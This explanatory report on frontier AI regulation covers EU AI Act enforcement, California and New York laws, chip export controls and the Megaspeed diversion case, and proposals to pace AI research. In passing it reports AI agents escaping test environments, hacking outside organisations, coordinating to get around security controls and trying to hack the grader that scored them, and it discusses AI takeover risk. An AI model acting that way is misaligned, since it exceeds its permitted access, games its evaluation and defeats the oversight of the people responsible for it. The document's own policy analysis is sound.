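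California's definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke out of a test and hacked another company, as OpenAI's did in the summer, might not qualify under either rule. But SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models more explicitly than European law does. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use.

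The law firm Steptoe describes California's SB 53 as narrower than earlier proposals, which included a "kill switch" and outside audits. New York also narrowed its bill. The legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the text much closer to California's law.

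Other rules depend on what people do with a model, whatever its size. The AI Act bans a few uses, including social scoring, and lists others as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing loan applicants. Companies that build systems for high-risk uses must manage the risks and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Heim and Koessler agree that compute thresholds make no sense here, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants just as a large one can. Anyone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for downstream defences should find this part of the Act the easiest to accept.

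### Identity checks by cloud providers

These duties work only if developers identify themselves, and a developer that wanted to avoid the rules might not. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out AI chips follow rules similar to those for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions.

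Under the scheme, the government and the industry would agree on a compute threshold and revise it as technology changes. A cloud company would identify any customer whose orders exceeded the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The proposal has an advantage over rules on chip sales because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller loses control of a chip on delivery.

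Any cloud company would notice a customer training the example model, which needs 16,000 chips for 65 days. But a customer who divided the work equally among four companies would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP at each, just under the threshold of 10^25, so someone would have to combine the companies' records to see that the total exceeded it. Splitting the run would make training slower and more complicated, which should deter some customers. The scheme would add little information about Google, which owns its chips, or about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose suppliers know who they are. It is most useful for finding large developers that are not already known.

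American officials came close to adopting a version of this. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to check any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such requirement.

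### Licensing

A disclosure law lets a developer release a model as long as it tells the authorities what it is doing, whereas a licensing law makes the developer wait for their approval. If the agency is slow or short of staff, the release is delayed. The need for approval makes licensing the stronger protection against a dangerous release, but also easier to abuse.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work much like the approval of a new medicine. The developer would show that the model meets safety standards and could then release it widely. A development licence would apply before training, and might require the company to protect its models against theft and assess the risks of the planned run. The case for this earlier control is that thieves can steal an unreleased model, and that developers use their models internally long before the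 public sees them. Such early control is less common in other industries, but experimental aircraft in the US need a special certificate before they fly, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

The 2023 paper supported licensing only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and signs that milder rules were inadequate. It warned that requiring a licence for the models of the time could be an excessive burden. The summer's incidents partly meet the first condition, since AI agents attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. It is too early to judge the second, because the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months and New York's law has not taken effect.

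A licensing agency would also need staff who understand frontier models as well as the applicants do. Without them, it would have to rely on the companies' explanations, which would raise the risk of the regulatory capture that Jeremy Howard and David Sacks warn about. Anderljung and colleagues suggest public support to limit smaller applicants' costs, but this would not give the agency the expertise it needs.

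Neither American law nor the AI Act requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would also allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would exceed California's maximum after four days.

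### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, and restrict or recall a model on the EU market. These powers also cover developers outside Europe that offer their models in the EU.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission may ask for access to a model's parameters, its source code and the computers that host it, including everything the developer's own employees can see. It may also order the developer to switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how the evaluators test its model. In an urgent case with a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary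 findings, and the Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. These powers are fairly close to those of a licensing agency, except that the Commission has to act first.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, which covered security, independent testing and how models are monitored after release, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

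OpenAI and Anthropic then received more specific ones. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their agents hacked outside organisations, but the office found these insufficient. The Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had announced no formal proceedings against either company.

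Because the incidents happened during testing, lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.

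The Commission reads the law differently. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act's introductory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this reading some support because it calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release. A duty to test before release would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release.

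The companies could answer that pre-release testing is a condition of release. A developer would then break the law only if it put a model on the market without testing it properly, and would have no obligations to the Commission for a model it kept in-house. This is a plausible reading of the text, but it would exclude the internal use of models for AI research, where many people who worry about recursive self-improvement expect the greatest danger.

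The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, conducted to gather data outside the laboratory. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company does not fit that definition well. The Commission may have an easier case if a model involved was already on sale in Europe, or if it can show that the developer's risk assessment for its released models was inadequate. Stanciuc's account suggests an argument about risk assessment.

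The timing could also complicate a fine, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI could argue that it should not be fined for conduct before 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case against a failure that continued after that date, such as leaving a deficient risk assessment in place. The same issue arises with an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required.

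Even a successful case might not change much. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions on a model can say it has fixed the problem or moved on to another model. He suggests requirements that address the next incident, such as keeping models off the internet until the developer has solved the safety problems. To impose such requirements well, the Commission needs people who can judge a company's technical claims. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026. The EU also plans to expand its capacity to test models, especially in cybersecurity, but Virkkunen does not aim to have this running until 2027.

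## The case for keeping advanced chips from rivals

European and American safety laws apply to Chinese developers only if they do business in those jurisdictions. Supporters of export controls want to keep the best AI chips from these developers to limit what they can build. The controls have supporters in both major American parties, in the security agencies and at Anthropic, while Nvidia has lobbied to sell more chips to China.

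Most supporters of export controls on advanced chips are mainly concerned with security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it worries rivals could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy through computer networks, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. With more chips, a rival could train a stronger model and run more copies of it, for instance as hacking agents.

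A lead also gives developers time to be cautious. An American developer that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a worrying model and still be nine months ahead. If it is only two months ahead, the same tests put it behind, and its executives will be under pressure to skip them. Some people who want AI development to slow down support export controls for this reason.

Chips are also the easiest input for a government to withhold, whereas a company can copy a rival's algorithms or train its own model on the outputs of the rival's model. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a country that can't get new ones falls further behind each year.

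The argument about time depends on the leader using its lead for caution, which the controls don't require. The Trump administration has tightened the controls while promising never to "stifle" AI at home. Nvidia objects that Chinese customers who can't buy American chips will buy Huawei's and so fund a competitor. How far Huawei could close the gap depends on how rivals respond, but the objection has influenced American policy, which has loosened and tightened several times.

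### How the controls work

American export law requires a licence for particular combinations of product, destination, buyer and use. For AI chips, the product category depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is:

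989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its total processing performance (TPP) score stays the same. The main limit is 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score. BIS also looks at performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without the density measure, a company could stay under the limit by splitting the same computing power across several small chips.

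The effect of a licence requirement depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse almost all of them, so the requirement can amount to a ban. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale and may attach conditions, and the requirement can amount to paperwork.

Some rules depend on the buyer or the purpose. A seller may need a licence even for a friendly country if it knows that the chips will go to a forbidden use, and export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Since November 2023, sales to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo have needed a licence wherever those companies operate. The industry had become unsure whether this still applied to their foreign subsidiaries, so BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements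 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Most Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan and may never pass through the US. American law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made item to US controls if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories all depend on American tools, so the rule lets the US restrict a shipment of chips from Taiwan to Malaysia. It also gives other governments a reason to complain that the US is regulating their trade.

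### Four years of changing rules

BIS introduced the first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China on 7 October 2022. The chip controls covered chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia then legally sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links, in China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for links and relied on TPP and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored just under 2,400 TPP but had fast memory that made it useful for inference. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

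The Biden administration's last attempt was much broader. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided the world into tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, while most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years unless they or their companies qualified for more. The rule also controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. American companies and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

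Many of the worldwide rule's requirements survived as conditions in individual deals. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorised sales to countries in the Middle East. Such deals are more flexible than a worldwide rule, but a buyer can't tell in advance what terms it will get.

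According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. A rule implemented this the next month by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. BIS set conditions on the supply of chips to American customers, factory capacity, the buyer's security and independent testing. It justified the change by citing the security benefits of American leadership in AI, the same reason the Biden administration gave for refusing such sales.

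### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company needed a licence to put the chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean company, which was free to buy them. BIS began mapping these rentals in August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

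The new rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is. The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 TPP:

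12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for sale to China | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes | 760 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | 333 |

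That is a small installation for frontier AI. The 760 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw about a megawatt before cooling. They would need almost four years to train the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model from the first section, which 16,000 chips could train in about 65 days. The rule therefore covers many data centres that are too small to train a frontier model in a useful time but large enough to serve one to customers. BIS says the rule is mainly meant to prevent training, although it also mentions running advanced models.

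Linked data centres count as one towards the threshold if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But ten unlinked sites with 700 H100s each might all stay below the threshold while giving Chinese customers 7,000 chips in total. These sites would be poor for training a large model, which needs fast connections, but would suit inference quite well. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

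The licence requirement still applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre starts with European customers and later takes on enough Chinese ones, whoever makes the change needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. The requirement also covers chips built into foreign-made equipment. American controls normally exempt foreign products that contain small amounts of American content, but Morrison Foerster points out that this rule does not. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. A company that uses its chips for both recommendations and language models will have to show which work is exempt.

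Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is the loss of new chips. BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing. The rule controls the chip and its use, but doesn't treat every remote session as an export. It doesn't ban the rentals, and BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule's strictness will depend on how many it approves.

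Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore build data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. BIS may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

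Chip factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model parameters, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS (2026), which issues such rules and will have to enforce this one. BIS also skipped the usual prior consultation by making it an "interim final" rule, a form that agencies often reserve for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Some will probably challenge BIS's view of past rentals, since Morrison Foerster calls several of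 the rule's claims about their legal status contestable.

The effects were quick. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had by early December counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled. Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. Some of this business may return once companies get licences.

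### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody keeps a public count of the restricted chips in China, so every figure is an estimate. In a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor problem or a serious failure of the controls.

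*Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger total, reporting that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis's commercial model, which tracks the production and destination of AI chips. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or fewer if many of the smuggled chips were older and less efficient. The 1.5-gigawatt figure covers several years and leaves out chips that Nvidia designed to meet the American limits. Outsiders can't easily check it because SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data as part of a product.

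Grunewald now estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Opponents of the controls can cite this as evidence of failure. Supporters can answer that China would have little more than half its present compute if the US had closed both routes, a larger effect than most new restrictions could be expected to have. Distinguishing the two routes matters because the US can cut off access to a rented chip within months by putting pressure on its owner, but has no practical way to recover a smuggled one.

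Much of the rental business was also legal. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, argues that the US government chose this system for good reasons. Renting kept the hardware outside China, where its owners could switch it off, and kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But until the US was willing to use that power, renting gave Chinese developers much of the benefit of owning the chips.

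### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China. According to Grunewald, it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. The rentals may have been legal, but American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also sent some of the hardware into China, which would have been illegal.

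On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company affiliated with Megaspeed. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Shao and others conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The allegations have not been tested in court. Servers worth $2.5 billion would contain about 67,000 H100s, assuming each eight-chip server costs $300,000. That is about four times as many chips as the example training run uses.

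The alleged method shows how hard physical checks can be. According to the Justice Department, the conspirators kept non-working replicas of the servers to show US inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counted the servers would have found the right number. To detect the swap, inspectors would have to switch the servers on, compare serial numbers or use location verification built into the chips.

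Megaspeed may not be the only large intermediary. In *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a journalist at The Information discussed a $7.5 billion gap in the accounting for chips that points to others. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

Officials were slow to act even after they became suspicious. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to check Megaspeed's sites with the Singapore police the following month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company around the same time. The Justice Department then took the lead and charged Shao about 18 months later.

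Part of the problem is that BIS has too few staff. It had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist published their study in 2025, and the new rule adds licence applications for five countries and a worldwide duty to check who is behind data centres' customers. Exporters will do most of the checking because they are liable for what they should have known, but they may not check thoroughly, since finding a problem could lose them a sale.

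The other part of the enforcement problem is politics. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China during a trade truce, ABC News reports. More inspectors would not fix this, because a government that uses chip controls as leverage in trade talks will sometimes choose not to enforce them.

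### Bills on chip location and remote access

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with location verification before export, and would make sellers tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The replica servers are a good argument for the bill, because a plastic copy can't respond to a signal sent to a chip. Nvidia's objection to remote off-switches applies less directly to location verification, since a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to disable it.

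As of mid-November 2026, chip tracking was still a proposal in the Senate, according to ABC News. Senators were also considering bills that would let Congress review licences for sales to China and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The House has already passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler that would extend export controls to remote access. Patel and colleagues expect that bill or something similar to advance now that the Megaspeed affair has weakened Nvidia's influence in Washington. The bill would give the November rule a firmer basis in statute and make it harder for a later administration to reverse.

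A location requirement would do less about chips that have already been smuggled. Manufacturers could add location verification to new chips, and perhaps to some existing ones through software updates, but a smuggler has no reason to install an update that reveals where the chip is.

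## The case for slowing frontier research by limiting its compute

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Unlike export controls, which the US uses to slow down foreign rivals, pacing would slow down its own leading developers. Supporters include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, employees of several other frontier developers and the sponsors of a new California bill. Most of their plans restrict research compute by limiting either how much a developer may use or which models may take part in the research.

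Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing AI to flattening a curve. A pause would halt progress and restart it later, perhaps in worse conditions, whereas a government that paces AI can let developers speed up when security is good and make them slow down when it isn't. Leicht also complained, on 18 November 2026, that nobody knew how pacing would work, so opponents attacked measures that supporters didn't want. A detailed plan appeared the same week, and California had a bill by 7 December.

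### Why supporters want more time

Suppose a developer needs three months to test a new model thoroughly. If it trains a better model once a year, the tests end nine months before the successor arrives. If AI agents cut that interval to two months, the successor arrives before the tests end, and a model still being tested may have helped to build it. Faster AI can also speed up some of the testing, but problems that involve long tasks, memory or groups of agents are hard to find in short tests, as annawang (2026) notes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

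In late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The signatories asked for the means to slow down, a milder demand than an immediate slowdown and easier to sign.

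Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his two reasons for slowing down is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers now use it to build the next generation of models. He fears that progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The other is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July, in which hundreds of agents coordinated to get around security controls, as a lawyer told Newsweek in *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6–12 months, a group of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable could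 take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The incident is good evidence that agents can work together against their developer's wishes, but much weaker evidence for the timing. The 6–12 month estimate is the judgement of one executive, Amodei, who does not show a calculation behind it.

He also says he didn't support calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the problems researchers need to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

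According to Parekh, Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the essay within hours. Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented, and Washington called it a hoax. The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei expects some of the most useful kinds of coordination to be "legally challenging" without government support.

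### Amodei's five principles

The sequel appeared on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
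3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen this period substantially.
5. Capability thresholds would stop a developer from training or deploying a more powerful model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

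The first three resemble duties that already exist in Europe or that Anthropic has accepted voluntarily. The fourth is an internal-use delay, which Amodei calls a "waiting period". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions: states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

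Amodei rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees on the last point. Its response to the essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The group would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown that includes China. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying near the front and pulling competitors towards better safety practices. Amodei admits that leading also accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's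 safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety benefits don't justify the acceleration.

Anthropic has already taken some steps on its own. Parekh reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision.

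Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens already moved, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. These steps put Anthropic at a real disadvantage, since its American competitors are rarely more than a few months away. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Parekh notes that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

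### How much time an internal-use delay buys

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much these delays would slow progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) did the same in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
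| 60–90 day internal-use delay | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day internal-use delay | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day internal-use delay | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day internal-use delay | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day internal-use delay | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
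| 14-day internal-use delay | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

A 60-day rule delays later milestones by more than 60 days because it applies to each new model in turn, and the delays add up. The effect is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly behind. None of these delays comes close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The agreement between the two sources is weak evidence because both used the same forecasting model. Lifland's figures for the 60–90 day rule also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

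The six-week wait in the last row of the table is long for a leading developer, but it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's staff keep finding better algorithms in the meantime. They can use all of them when the training run starts. In an earlier post, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls this build-up a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden jump when training resumes. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, but the general point holds for any rule that only postpones training runs.

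In annawang's design, an internal-use delay starts when the developer files a hash with an auditor, which is a short fingerprint of a model's exact parameters. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until the delay ends. The delay would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. An auditor could release a version early in an emergency, for example to fight a harmful model that was already causing damage. The developer could keep training the model during the delay, because a ban on further training would encourage it to submit fewer versions for testing and would create the same overhang.

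### Counting research compute

The AI Futures Project's plan would limit research compute directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a five-step procedure in which developers publish audited figures for how they use their chips and then shift compute away from capabilities research.

First, the company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours used, the type of chip, and who or what started the job. For research jobs, the company also records the code, the datasets, and any AI agents that launched the job or that the job launched.

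Next, it converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job using both AI and human review. Anything that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety. That includes experiments, data preparation, training, and running internal agents that support this work. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define the category precisely and that many cases are borderline. They mainly want to prevent work that produces large capability gains from being counted in another category.

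The third step is publication. The web version of the plan, Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), suggests a report every two weeks. Each report would include an estimate of the error and describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from outside capabilities research, with large jobs more likely to be chosen. Readers could then object if a supposed safety project was obviously about making models smarter.

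In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic procedure, but they think stronger technical checks could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's whole fleet, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%.

Finally, a cap limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. The authors illustrate this with an imaginary company:

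| Use of compute | Before pacing | After pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 64% is an example, and no company has published such a figure. Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's research and development in 2025 was closer to half. A company that starts at 50% has less to cut, so the cap would slow it less.

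In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid most of the classification problem. A company would devote at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety research, and would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. Nobody would need to judge whether a project was about safety, because a company has little reason to publish work on making its models more capable when competitors can copy it. The drawback is that some safety research is too sensitive to publish, though the proposal allows limited exceptions.

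Lifland argues that audited compute disclosures are necessary for nearly every form of pacing. A regulator that enforces an internal-use delay, for instance, has to know that the new model isn't running on chips the company left out of its records. He would like companies to start making these disclosures before any law requires them, so that a later law could rely on a tested method.

Compute caps and internal-use delays also slow research in different ways. A cap immediately leaves fewer chips for experiments. A delay matters more once AI does most of the research, because the company then loses the use of its best AI researchers. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate the cap as similar or slightly better and would prefer to combine the two. Both policies differ from Amodei's fifth principle, which would require regulators to decide whether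 a model's safety had kept up with its abilities. Experts disagree about how to measure that, but anyone who trusts the records can check a percentage.

### What a 15% cap would do

Larsen and Dean "roughly estimate" that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the period when AI improves itself rapidly) by a year. They say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

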